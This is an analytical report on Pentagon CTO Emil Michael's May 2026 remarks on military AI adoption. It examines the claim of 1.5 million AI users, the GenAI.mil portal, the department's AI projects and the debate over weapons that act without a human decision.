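# Emil Michael's May 2026 SOF Week remarks on Pentagon AI adoption and battlefield use

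## The panel in Tampa and what Emil Michael said

Emil Michael is the US under secretary of war for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. On Wednesday 20 May 2026, he told an audience in Tampa, Florida, that about 1.5 million people in the Department of War now used artificial intelligence (AI), up from about 80,000 before he took the job. He described how the department uses AI in offices, in intelligence and in combat, and he argued that some weapons should act without waiting for a human decision. The Department of Defense has used the name "Department of War" since September 2025. *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the name as a "secondary title".

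Michael spoke at Special Operations Forces (SOF) Week, the yearly convention for the troops who carry out raids, rescues and other small, high-risk missions, and for the companies that sell to them. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which trains, equips and commands those troops, hosts it with the Global SOF Foundation. Attendance figures vary. *SOF Week 2026* (DVIDS, 2026), from the military's image service, reports more than 20,000 people, with more than 75 partner nations represented. *ASD SO/LIC Addresses SOF Week 2026* (Olay, 2026) reports about 30,000 people and roughly 700 vendors.

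The organisers called the session "The Asymmetric Edge: Lethal AI & Autonomy in Special Operations". A preview two days earlier, Military Embedded Systems' *SOF Week panel on lethal AI and autonomous systems* (2026), listed its themes as moving autonomous prototypes into the field, investing in the defence industry and treating data as a weapon system. Michael was the only official on stage, and the other three work for firms with a commercial interest in the subject. Lauren Bedula, the moderator, is managing director of Beacon Global Strategies, a national security advisory firm. Tara Murphy Dougherty is chief executive of Govini, which sells software for managing military purchases and supply chains. She said Govini had mapped a small drone's suppliers, down to the wooden propeller, before the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, suddenly raised demand for the drone. Peter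 Tague is managing partner of US Innovative Technology, a venture capital firm that backs defence technology. He praised the Pentagon's drone purchases as the kind of clear, lasting demand that investors need, but warned of a "hype cycle" in which private money outruns what the government buys. Neither of the two main accounts of the session records anyone challenging Michael on safety or law.

### Michael's office

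Michael was chief business officer of Uber from 2013 to 2017 and helped start its self-driving car group, according to his official Department of War biography, *Emil Michael*. He had also worked at the Pentagon as a special assistant to the secretary of defense, and later sat on the Defense Business Board, which advises the department on management. He took office on 20 May 2025, according to a Department of War notice, a year to the day before the panel.

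His office has gained a good deal of authority over AI since then. The department's main AI body is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which was formed from several smaller technology offices and became fully operational in 2022. It used to answer directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under Michael. The CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up the adoption of AI, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some former officials worried it would look like a demotion. Michael answered that criticism three weeks after Tampa, in a conversation published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, as *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026). He said that the secretary of war has 55 direct reports and cannot give much time to any of them, whereas he himself could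 give time to six organisations.

The six came together in an overhaul that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem* names them:

- the CDAO;
- the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-shot research;
- the Defense Innovation Unit, which gives start-ups a quick route to a contract;
- the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses of existing weapons;
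- the Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to suppliers;
- the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees test ranges.

Michael also oversees the Missile Defense Agency. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* described him as the department's sole chief technology officer, with authority over its technical direction. Hegseth has since changed part of this arrangement by ordering a separate portfolio manager for unmanned systems, as Williams (2026) reported in July in *Under new management*.

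Michael ran most of the work he described in Tampa, so he was in a position to know the figures but also had good reason to present them favorably.

### The claims and who reported them

Nearly everything known about the session comes from a news story the Department of War (2026) wrote the same day and a longer article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, *The Asymmetric Edge* (2026). The magazine article includes a photograph taken on 3 June, so it appeared at least two weeks after the session. No recording or transcript appears to be public. After the event, the organisers' site, SOF Week (2026), had a "stay tuned" message about the year's content.

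Together, the two accounts give the following sequence, though Michael may have spoken in a different order. He began with the growth in users, to about half of a workforce of more than three million. He divided the department's use of AI into three layers and called the third, warfighting, the most important. His example was the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion plan to buy about 200,000 small armed drones by 2027. He said the department had scrapped a purchasing system in which a few approved companies had little reason to improve their products.

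He moved from single drones to swarms, groups of drones that coordinate their movements. He argued that a swarm mixing several makers' drones would have far more combat power than one tied to a single supplier, and put the gain at "10 to 100x". He said the science behind anti-drone lasers is ready, but engineering problems of cost, size, durability and range remain. In his view, weapons should not have to wait for a person in cases such as sweeping mines, intercepting missiles from space and firing lasers at drone swarms. He also credited Operation Epic Fury with compressing years of progress in military AI into two months. On recruiting, he conceded that the Pentagon cannot match private salaries and said it appeals instead to patriotism and the value of a few years' government work in a later career.

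The two articles overlap less than one would expect:

| Claim | Department of War | Inside Unmanned Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Growth to 1.5 million users | Paraphrase | Absent |
| Three layers of use | Layers in paraphrase; a quotation on combat | Layers in paraphrase, the first one different; a quotation on analysts |
| Drone purchases | Sums in paraphrase; a quotation on opening up the market | No sums; quotations on the old system and the new |
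| Mixed swarms | Absent | Argument in paraphrase; "10 to 100x" in quotation marks |
| Lasers | Absent | Readiness in paraphrase; a quotation on their priority |
| Weapons acting without a human decision | Absent | Examples in paraphrase; two short quotations on the debate |
| Recruiting | Appeal to patriotism quoted; numbers in paraphrase | Goal in paraphrase |

The department's official story omits Michael's remarks about lasers, swarms and taking people out of the decision to fire. The last omission matters most, because his position is in tension with what Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads SOCOM, the host command, had told the same convention a day earlier. Bradley promised that there would "always be a human in the loop" when his forces use violence, Task & Purpose reported. The department may have left the subject out to save space or out of caution, but it did not explain the omission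 in its story.

In the magazine's account, Michael's only quoted words are that the debate is "a little ideological" and "should be more practical". The stronger claim, that removing the human in such cases is an operational necessity and does not compromise values, is the magazine's paraphrase, though probably a fair one. In the Hudson Institute transcript, which software generated and editors lightly corrected, Michael discussed the same three cases at length as examples he had once put to the leadership of the AI company Anthropic. He therefore very likely used them in Tampa too, but the transcript cannot confirm how he qualified them there.

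The two accounts conflict on recruiting. According to the official version, the department had hired several hundred recent graduates and hoped to hire several hundred more by the end of the year. Inside Unmanned Systems reported a goal of several thousand by the same date, through a programme called Tech Force. Tech Force belongs to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, so the larger figure may include people bound for other departments, or it may be a mistake.

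*Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), a trade site's retelling of the official story, puts quotation marks around a sentence on how few companies could once sell drones to the Pentagon. That sentence is the reporter's paraphrase in the official story, so it is unsafe to quote as Michael's. The official story directly quotes only the words after it, about having blown "all that up", and the magazine quotes them too.

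### Three layers

The department named the layers as enterprise, intelligence and warfighting, but Inside Unmanned Systems described the first as a foundation of sensing and data collection. The department's version is almost certainly right, because Michael used the same scheme both before and after the panel. "One is enterprise, or corporate," he told reporters in December 2025 (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*). The magazine may have been reporting a point about the data that the other two layers depend on.

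The enterprise layer is office work common to any large organisation, such as drafting, summarising and searching through rules. Michael's examples include writing a job description. In the intelligence layer, software goes through material that people have no time to examine, such as satellite images, and points analysts to whatever looks unusual. "We're not trying to remove human analysts," he said in Tampa.

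The warfighting layer is harder to define because Michael has described it in different ways. In December he told reporters that it meant "logistics, planning, modeling and simulation". In Tampa he spoke of AI inside the systems that troops use, to make them faster, more precise and "as lethal as possible". Both descriptions can be true, but they cover very different tasks. Planning fuel deliveries and helping to time an air strike both count as warfighting, but a mistake in the second can kill the wrong people within minutes. One therefore needs to know which task AI performs to judge a claim that it has reached the warfighting layer.

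Generative AI is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of text, images or computer code and produces new material of the same kind on request. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. In December Michael named Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google as the companies investing on the scale such models require, and at Hudson he ruled out having the Pentagon build its own. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task of several steps, using files or other software, with little prompting. An agent might find a report, compare it with last year's and draft a reply, whereas a chatbot summarises a report it has been given. Not all military AI is generative. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used models that recognise objects in drone video.

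### The seven projects behind the layers

The layers come from the Department of War's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, issued four months before Michael spoke. In it, Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven "pace-setting projects", each under a single leader. The project leaders must show progress every month to the deputy secretary and to Michael, and had six months to get a first version to users. That deadline was about seven weeks away on the day of the panel. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and gave Michael's office a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

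The Department of War's official announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists the projects under the same three headings. Six days before the panel, Cameron Stanley, who runs the CDAO, gave a congressional subcommittee some more detail in Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*.

**Enterprise**

- *GenAI.mil*: a web portal that gives staff access to commercial frontier models.
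- *Enterprise Agents*: a standard way to build and deploy agents for office work.

**Intelligence**

- *Open Arsenal*: a faster route from technical intelligence to new weapons, "in hours not years".
- *Project Grant*: an attempt to replace fixed ways of deterring an enemy with pressure that commanders can adjust and whose effects they can read.

**Warfighting**

- *Swarm Forge*: a competition in which elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, and against it. Stanley described it as a programme for semi-autonomous swarms.
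- *Agent Network*: agents that help commanders to run a battle, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.
- *Ender's Foundry*: simulations for developing tactics and for working out how people and machines fight best together.

Project Grant is the vaguest of these, and Stanley did little to clarify it. He told the subcommittee that Project Grant and Open Arsenal break down barriers between data the department holds under two bodies of law, one for military operations and one for intelligence.

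The list covers only part of what Michael talked about in Tampa. Drone Dominance is a separate purchasing programme, although Stanley said that its team helps to test Swarm Forge. Lasers belong to another of Michael's lists. Sourcery's *Inside DoW w/ Emil Michael* sets out his six "critical technology areas", which include applied AI and "scaled directed energy". The Maven Smart System is also not one of the seven, and it is older than the strategy. It is targeting and intelligence software that grew out of Project Maven, and US forces used it heavily against Iran.

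The user count, the best-known number from a panel on lethal AI, mostly measures the use of office software in the enterprise layer. At Hudson, Michael attributed the jump from 80,000 users to the department's opening of Google's Gemini models to staff on its unclassified networks. He said of the risks at that level that "we're talking about the average employee".

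## What the figure of 1.5 million AI users counts

The Department of War did not define a user when it published Michael's figure of 1.5 million. The word can mean at least four things, and for the same software they can give totals several times apart:

- A *unique user* has used the service at least once in the period counted. If the period begins at launch, the total can only rise, because a person who tried the service once and gave up stays in it.
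- A *weekly user* has used it at least once in a given week.
- A *daily user* has used it on a given day.
- A *heavy user* uses it often. Whoever does the counting decides how often, and Pentagon officials prefer the term "power user".

Suppose all ten people in an office try a new chatbot in January. By May, four use it in a typical week, two on a typical day, and one nearly every day. A manager could truthfully report the number of users as ten (unique users), four (weekly users), two (daily users) or one (heavy users).

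### The counts from February to September 2026

Michael spoke in Tampa of AI users in general. Most other official counts cover GenAI.mil, which opened on 9 December 2025. In order, with the original wording where it helps to show what officials were counting, they are:

- 2 February: "1.1 million unique users" to date, according to a Pentagon official in DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.
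- Later in February: more than "one million unique users", in the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.
- 23 April: more than 1.2 million "discrete users", according to Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026).
- 14 May: "over 1.2 million users", in Stanley's statement to Congress.
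- 20 May: about 1.5 million "AI-users", in the Department of War's paraphrase of Michael's remarks in Tampa.
- 22 May: 1.3 million users, from a LinkedIn post by Michael's own office, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).
- 12 June: 1.5 million people "using AI every day", in Michael's words at the Hudson Institute.
- 23 June: over 1.6 million who "have used GenAI.mil", in a notice from the CDAO (2026).
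- 2 July: almost 1.7 million, as reported by Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Four days later Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, rounded this up to 1.7 million.
- 13 August: 1.7 million "active users", in CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026).
- 22 September: 1.7 million who "have used" it, about half a million of them "power users", according to Michael's deputy, James Mazol, in Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*.
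- 24 September: more than 2 million in one week, as reported by Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

In February, April, late June and on 22 September, officials were clearly counting everyone who had used the portal at least once, so most of the series is a running total. About two-thirds of the 1.7 million had used it within eight weeks of the launch, and the next 600,000 first used it over about five months.

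The "active users" in the August CNAS essay are probably the same people officials counted in their running total, because the number matches the total officials gave before and after the essay. The label is more flattering because in the software industry an active user is normally someone who has used a product recently, for instance in the past month. The essay gives no such period. Its writer, Joshua Marcuse, has an interest in the platform's success because he is director of defence strategy at Google Public Sector, which supplies the portal's Gemini models.

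The three counts from May are inconsistent. Within nine days, officials put the total at 1.2 million, then 1.5 million, then 1.3 million, but a running total cannot fall. The two lower figures were probably out of date. Stanley repeated the number Glassman had given three weeks earlier. He also said more than 60,000 AI agents had been deployed through the platform, although Glassman had already announced 100,000. If the number of users grew steadily from 1.1 million on 2 February to 1.6 million on 23 June, it would have been about 1.48 million on 20 May, close to Michael's figure. Growth may not have been that steady, and Michael may have included people who used only other AI tools. But his 1.5 million was very likely a fair count of the people who had used AI at work at least once.

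### The share of the workforce

The official account of the panel gave the figure as 1.5 million users out of a workforce of 3 million, or 50%. At Hudson three weeks later, Michael gave it as 1.5 million out of 3.5 million people, or 43%. Marcuse wrote that 1.7 million users were more than 42% of the "total defense population", which implies a population of about 4 million. Those 1.7 million would be 57% of the department's usual figure of 3 million.

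The gap probably exists because the speakers counted different groups as staff. DefenseScoop reported that more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors had access to GenAI.mil. Contractors are especially hard to count.

All of these percentages also overstate the share of current staff who have tried the portal, because they divide a running total, which includes people who have since left the department, by the present workforce. Glassman mentioned that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation programme, and service members leave every month. The overstatement is probably small after only a few months.

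Half is still a high share for an organisation of this kind. Glassman doubted that use would ever reach 100%, because "we have a lot of mechanics" and many others who do not work at a desk.

### Whether 1.5 million people use AI every day

At Hudson, Michael said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", a much stronger claim than the official story had reported from Tampa. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quoted the sentence but left the daily claim out of its headline. Three days later, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described the platform as having "1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its December launch". In less than four weeks, the figure had changed from a running total to a count of daily users.

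Michael's deputy, Mazol, gave a figure a third as large in September, when he told a conference that about half a million people "seem to be using generative AI pretty much every day to do their jobs". The number is an estimate, since he introduced it with "I would say" and gave no threshold for a power user. But the total number of users had grown since Michael spoke. If both men were right, daily use would have fallen by about two-thirds over the summer, and the other counts show no sign of such a drop.

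The number of prompts is a separate check on the user figure. A prompt is one request a user types to an AI model, and a normal conversation takes several. Michael's office reported more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in some 160 days, or one every three to four days. Adjusting for users who had joined only recently shortens the average gap to about three days. Since most people do not work at weekends, that would be roughly one prompt every two working days.

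The same total also limits the possible number of daily users. There were about 110 working days between the launch and late May, so the platform received roughly half a million prompts per working day. The average number of daily users could not have been much above half a million, even if each sent only one prompt a day. At five prompts each, it would have been about 100,000.

Traffic was presumably heavier in May than in December, so the average somewhat understates use when Michael spoke. If use had climbed steadily from zero, traffic in late May would have been double the average, or about a million prompts a day. That is still too few for 1.5 million people to have sent one each. The Army's separate chatbot could not have made up the difference, since it had only thousands of daily users.

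Michael's statement is therefore almost certainly wrong if taken literally. He may have meant "every day" loosely, as in "these days", or attached the phrase to the wrong number. Mazol's half a million is a better figure for regular use, equal to about 29% of everyone who had tried the portal and 17% of a workforce of 3 million. The prompt data cannot confirm it because they stop four months earlier, but it does not require an implausible rise in use.

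### Two million in one week

The latest count is the hardest to reconcile with the rest because its figure for weekly users is higher than the 1.7 million people who Mazol, two days earlier, said had ever used the service. Weekly users are a subset of that total, so they can't outnumber it. Graham's article attributes the latest count to the Pentagon's top AI officer, the post that Stanley holds.

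Mazol's total may have been out of date, because officials had been using it since the start of July. If the portal had kept adding users at its average February-to-June pace, the total would have reached about 1.9 million by late September. The department had also announced at the end of August that ChatGPT and Grok were available alongside Gemini, which may have drawn enough new users to make up the difference.

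That would remove the contradiction, but it is unlikely, because nearly everyone who had ever tried the portal would have had to return in the same week, including those who had opened it once in December out of curiosity. A simpler explanation is that the 2 million counts something other than people, such as visits or accounts, or that it is a new running total that somebody described as weekly. It is safer not to use the figure as a measure of weekly use unless the department explains how it was counted.

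Stanley's office has since changed its name from the CDAO to the Super Intelligence Office. The department's 18 November announcement, which appears in Soldier Systems' *Archive for the 'AI / ML' Category* (2026), contains no newer count of AI users.

### The baseline of 80,000

The starting figure is in worse shape than the 1.5 million. Officials have attached it to three different dates:

- In Tampa, Michael said that the department had an average of about 80,000 AI users before he took the job, which was in May 2025.
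- At Hudson, he said that there were 80,000 users in December 2025.
- In September, Mazol said that roughly 80,000 people were using generative AI when the second Trump administration came in, which was in January 2025.

All three can be right only if the number of users hardly changed for eleven months. Constantin's version adds a fourth meaning, in which the 80,000 were already using GenAI.mil itself when it launched. That cannot be right, because a new portal starts with no users, so the 80,000 must have been using older tools.

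The best documented of those tools is NIPRGPT, a chatbot for unclassified work that the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024. Air Force Times reported that year that more than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force had "experimented" with it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* says the chatbot reached that number within three months, and that 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by the time the Air Force decided to close it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that it held the data of over 700,000 users.

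At Hudson, Michael gave a figure of 80,000 for a month in which one of the department's chatbots had already had almost nine times as many unique users. The Army also had a chatbot called CamoGPT, and some staff used a commercial product called AskSage.

Michael's 80,000 may come from that early NIPRGPT count. No official appears to have said so, and the match could be a coincidence. But it fits Mazol's explanation of the 80,000, which was that staff then relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. If this is the origin, the baseline counts people from two military services who had tried one chatbot by about September 2024. The count would have been four months old when the administration took office, eight months old when Michael did, and well over a year old when GenAI.mil opened.

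The official account of the panel calls the 80,000 an average. People don't normally average a running total, so Michael may instead have meant the number of people who used AI in a typical month or on a typical day. A monthly average is easier to believe than a daily one. WIRED's *The US Army Is Using 'CamoGPT' to Purge DEI From Training Materials* cites a CamoGPT engineer who said the tool had only around 4,000 daily users in 2025, and DefenseScoop (2026) still put its daily use in the thousands in January. If the 80,000 is an average, it could be accurate, but it would count regular users, while the 1.5 million counts everyone who had ever tried the tools.

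### How much AI use has grown

The department correctly calculated the increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million people as 1,775%, since the additional 1,420,000 is 17.75 times the original 80,000. But both numbers are rounded, and they are too imprecise to justify a four-digit percentage. With the 1.3 million that Michael's office published the same week, the increase would be 1,525%.

The choice of what to compare matters far more than the rounding:

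| What is compared | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The department's own figures | 80,000 "AI-users" | 1.5 million "AI-users" | 1,775% |
| People who had ever used the tool | 700,000 on NIPRGPT by late 2025 | 1.5 million by May 2026 | 114% |
| Regular users, if the 80,000 was an average | 80,000 | About 500,000 near-daily users in September 2026 | 525% |

The second comparison, the closest to like for like, shows use slightly more than doubling. It is still imperfect, because NIPRGPT gained its 700,000 users over a year and a half, and many of them may have stopped using it long before the end. The figure also leaves out anyone who used only CamoGPT or AskSage, so the number of people who had tried a military chatbot by then was probably higher. The third comparison depends on a guess about what Michael meant by an average. If he meant a monthly average, the comparison understates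 the growth, because more people use a tool once a month than nearly every day.

Many early users of GenAI.mil had probably already used AI at work. The Air Force planned to switch off NIPRGPT on 31 December, three weeks after the new portal opened, so its users needed a replacement. If all 700,000 NIPRGPT users had moved to GenAI.mil, they would have made up nearly two-thirds of its 1.1 million users at the start of February. The real share was surely smaller, but a large part of the apparent growth may have come from people changing tools.

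The speed of the launch is better evidence that something changed. NIPRGPT attracted about 80,000 people in its first three months, or about 900 a day, while GenAI.mil attracted 1.1 million in eight weeks, or about 20,000 a day. Both figures count people who had tried the tool since its release, so they measure the same thing. NIPRGPT was an experiment whose early users came from two services, and the Army blocked it, whereas GenAI.mil was open to the whole department from the start. That difference in access supports Michael's explanation at Hudson that staff already knew from their private lives what AI could do but had lacked a clear, permitted way to use it at work.

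Besides curiosity and easy access, pressure from leaders also led people to use the portal. Hegseth told practically all employees to use it, and a Navy spokesperson called it the service's "mandated platform". Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it. A person who logs in once because of an order adds as much to the running total as someone who depends on the portal for daily work.

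Glassman called the number of users "an interesting indicator" but said he was not very concerned about it. He wanted to see efficiency gains, and he did not expect "cold, hard metrics" for all of them.

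## What staff do with GenAI.mil and what limits its use

More than three million people have access to GenAI.mil because the department put it on nearly everyone's work computer. About half a million seem to use it almost every working day. The department has published a few examples of the tool helping people work faster or better, but no measurements.

### How the portal works

Staff open GenAI.mil on a government computer, pick a model and type a request. They can also attach files for the model to search or summarise. For almost nine months, GenAI.mil offered only Google's models. The department then added ChatGPT and Grok on the same day, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A contract dispute with Anthropic ended plans to add its model, Claude.

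| Addition | Date | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government (Google) | 9 December 2025 | Chat, ask questions about documents, get answers that draw on stored web pages |
| Agent-building tool | March 2026 | Build a custom assistant without writing code |
| ChatGPT Mil (OpenAI) | 31 August 2026 | Chat, upload files, group work into projects, save instructions for a recurring job as a "custom GPT" |
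| Grok for Government (Starshield AI) | 31 August 2026 | Choose between automatic, fast and expert reasoning, set up workspaces and projects, save methods as reusable "playbooks" |

Headlines on the trade site MeriTalk mention the agent-building tool. A Department of War release mentions the ChatGPT functions, and the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* mentions the Grok functions. The models overlap a great deal, and the choice between them is partly a matter of taste. A defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

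Document search uses retrieval-augmented generation. The software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer from them. The answer's quality depends heavily on which documents are in the set. With the military's earlier chatbots, staff assembled the set themselves, for example from the regulations that govern their own job. A defence official told DefenseScoop for *The era of GenAI.mil is here* that Gemini on GenAI.mil also drew by default on stored copies of web pages. Google marks passages from these copies with citations, and users can switch the feature off.

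All three models may handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. They have passed Impact Level 5, the department's highest cloud security rating for unclassified data. Secret and top secret work runs on separate networks. In September, Michael's deputy, Mazol, said the department would put frontier models on those networks too, Harper reported. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from the special operations advocacy group SOAA, mentions classified programmes that the department announced in May for Levels 6 and 7. However, Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov on background that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat.

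Adding a new supplier takes months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the model's addition on 9 February, and staff got it on 31 August. A former defence official told Nextgov that the work in between is "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds a closed environment for the model, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. The first version of ChatGPT took nearly seven months, against the 30-day target in Hegseth's strategy memo, though later versions may arrive faster now that the environment exists.

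### From the pop-up to office work

On 9 December 2025, staff saw a pop-up when they logged on to their computers, with the line "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether they had been hacked. Hegseth settled the question the same day with a video and a memo, in which he told everyone to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The people DefenseScoop interviewed, most of them anonymously, said the department had given them no formal training and few rules beyond a ban on uploading personal data. That ban was awkward to follow because performance reviews and award nominations, which are about named people, were among the first uses staff described.

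Staff also used the tool early on for other routine writing, including emails, memos and orders. An infantry corporal used the model to write whole sets of standard operating procedures. He drafted an outline, told the model exactly what he wanted, and checked its output. The model suggested points he had not considered, and his superiors praised the result. A reservist found the 60-day training plans it produced usable, but they lacked the terms of military doctrine and contained some "AI slop". A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use the tool until somebody told him which tasks it was for.

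Staff also disagreed about whether GenAI.mil was an improvement. One defence official said people were "furious" that it could do less than NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot it replaced, while the senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had provided, if not the best. Both could be right, because the first was complaining about missing functions and the second was praising how naturally the model wrote.

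The department has since set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to give people more help, led by two captains, one from the Army and one from the Air Force. The team places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to build AI into their routines, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. By working alongside a unit, the experts can find out which of its tasks the tool suits, something neither the pop-up nor the memo explained.

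### The savings officials claim

Michael's main example is a report to Congress. At the Hudson Institute he imagined an employee who loads the source papers into the system and has it draft the report in five hours, a job that "would otherwise take 200 hours of staffing time". He did not name the report or say whether the five hours included checking the draft. Because the employee was imaginary, the example is better treated as an illustration than as a result.

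Glassman, the official who announced the 100,000 agents, described a real case in which a short-staffed team owed Congress a report. He told the team to do its best with GenAI.mil, and about a week later its members told him the result was "the best report we've written in the past five years", DefenseScoop reported. He did not identify the report either, and the praise came from the team that wrote it.

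Time savings on congressional reports would be small overall, even if Michael's figure were typical. The department owed Congress about 1,400 such reports in 2020, according to figures from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cited in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). Saving 195 hours on each would free 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 150 full-time employees in a workforce of three million. A large benefit would have to come from small savings on the emails, forms and summaries that hundreds of thousands of people handle every day, and those savings are much harder to observe.

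The 100,000 agents are evidence that staff used GenAI.mil, but they don't show whether it helped. Glassman said staff had built the agents within two weeks but did not say how many were still in use.

Michael has a more ambitious goal for AI in military planning. He told the Hudson audience that writing orders in a conflict is a "multi-week process with tons of paper" that he wanted to cut to an hour. He described this as a problem for one of the pace-setting projects to solve, so it is not one of the savings already made.

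### What auditors and researchers have measured

No audit, survey or controlled study of GenAI.mil's accuracy or of the time it saves appears to be public. In June 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General opened a review of how far the department had acted on earlier recommendations about AI. The notice, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists five earlier reports on other subjects: language software at the intelligence agencies, the CDAO's governance and purchasing, the Maven targeting system, and, in two cases, quantum technology.

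Outside auditors have less information about AI use at the Department of Defense than at other departments. When GAO studied generative AI at 12 federal agencies, it could review lists of AI uses from only 11, because Defense does not have to submit one. In a separate review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including Defense, GAO recommended that all four change their policies so that officials systematically collect lessons from each purchase, and Defense agreed.

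Michael said that his office does "case studies" of what people use the portal for and spreads the good ideas. This is a sensible way to teach staff but a poor way to measure the average benefit, because people don't tend to write up the time they wasted on bad drafts. Glassman compared the problem to measuring what staff gained when they moved from typewriters to PCs and Microsoft Word. That is a fair comparison for the department as a whole, but the benefit on single tasks is easier to measure. The department could give similar reports to teams with and without the tool, count all the hours, including those spent on checking, and have experts grade the results without knowing which teams used it. To measure the effect of training, it could compare people who have taken the course with those still waiting for a place.

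Evidence from other offices is mixed. Rogelberg's article summarises several sources from 2026:

- Goldman Sachs analysts noted that AI saves workers up to an hour a day, but that productivity gains across the economy are modest at best because too few firms have adopted it.
- In a Census Bureau survey, 19.5% of firms used AI in May, and 36.1% of those with more than 250 employees.
- More than half of the workers in a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand. Only 9% trusted AI with complex tasks.

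The Census figures count firms, so they aren't comparable to the share of Pentagon staff who have tried GenAI.mil. The Pentagon would count as one large adopter. WalkMe helps companies get staff to use their software, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to staff who don't. The finding on trust still fits what the corporal and the reservist told DefenseScoop, since both were satisfied with routine documents they could check themselves.

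If each of the half-million near-daily users saved an hour every working day, GenAI.mil would save roughly the work of 62,000 full-time employees at most. That is fewer than the department's recent net loss of around 80,000 civilians. About 110,000, or 14%, left within a year of Hegseth's arrival and some 30,000 joined, according to GAO findings reported by Defense One (2026). The true saving is probably well below 62,000, because an hour a day is the top of Goldman's range. Many of the heaviest users are also presumably service members or contractors, whose spare hours do not fill civilian vacancies.

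### Errors, leaks and the comparison with a web browser

Users and outside experts worried mainly that the model would get something wrong and that information would reach people who should not see it.

Errors matter even in office work, because some military paperwork protects lives. Staff asked DefenseScoop whether they should use AI for a unit's risk assessment before shooting practice or the weather analysis before a drone flight, and who would be to blame if a mistake hurt somebody. The stored web pages made errors more likely. The defence official who described them called the default setting "catastrophic for accuracy" in any context, which is too strong for a routine email but reasonable for a safety document. The official added that the average user would not know the setting existed.

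Leaks are a risk because models give better answers when they have more context. Tyler Saltsman, a former Army officer, warned that people paste in planning details, internal emails and tactics for this reason. He runs EdgeRunner AI, which sells the military a different kind of system, but several service members shared his concern. They wanted to know who could read their prompts and whether the suppliers would train models on them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train on it, which at least partly answers the question about training. The portal may also have reduced one kind of leak, because some troops had previously done administrative work with public chatbots, where the department could not control what happened to the text.

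At Hudson, the interviewer, Dan Patt, asked Michael about hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes make with complete confidence, and about staff who might leave their work to AI. Michael replied that there are "risks in everything". He said that the department had clear written policies, that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long course with Google, and that more were on a waiting list. He said the portal was "not that different" from a web browser, which staff can also misuse and which the department also has rules for.

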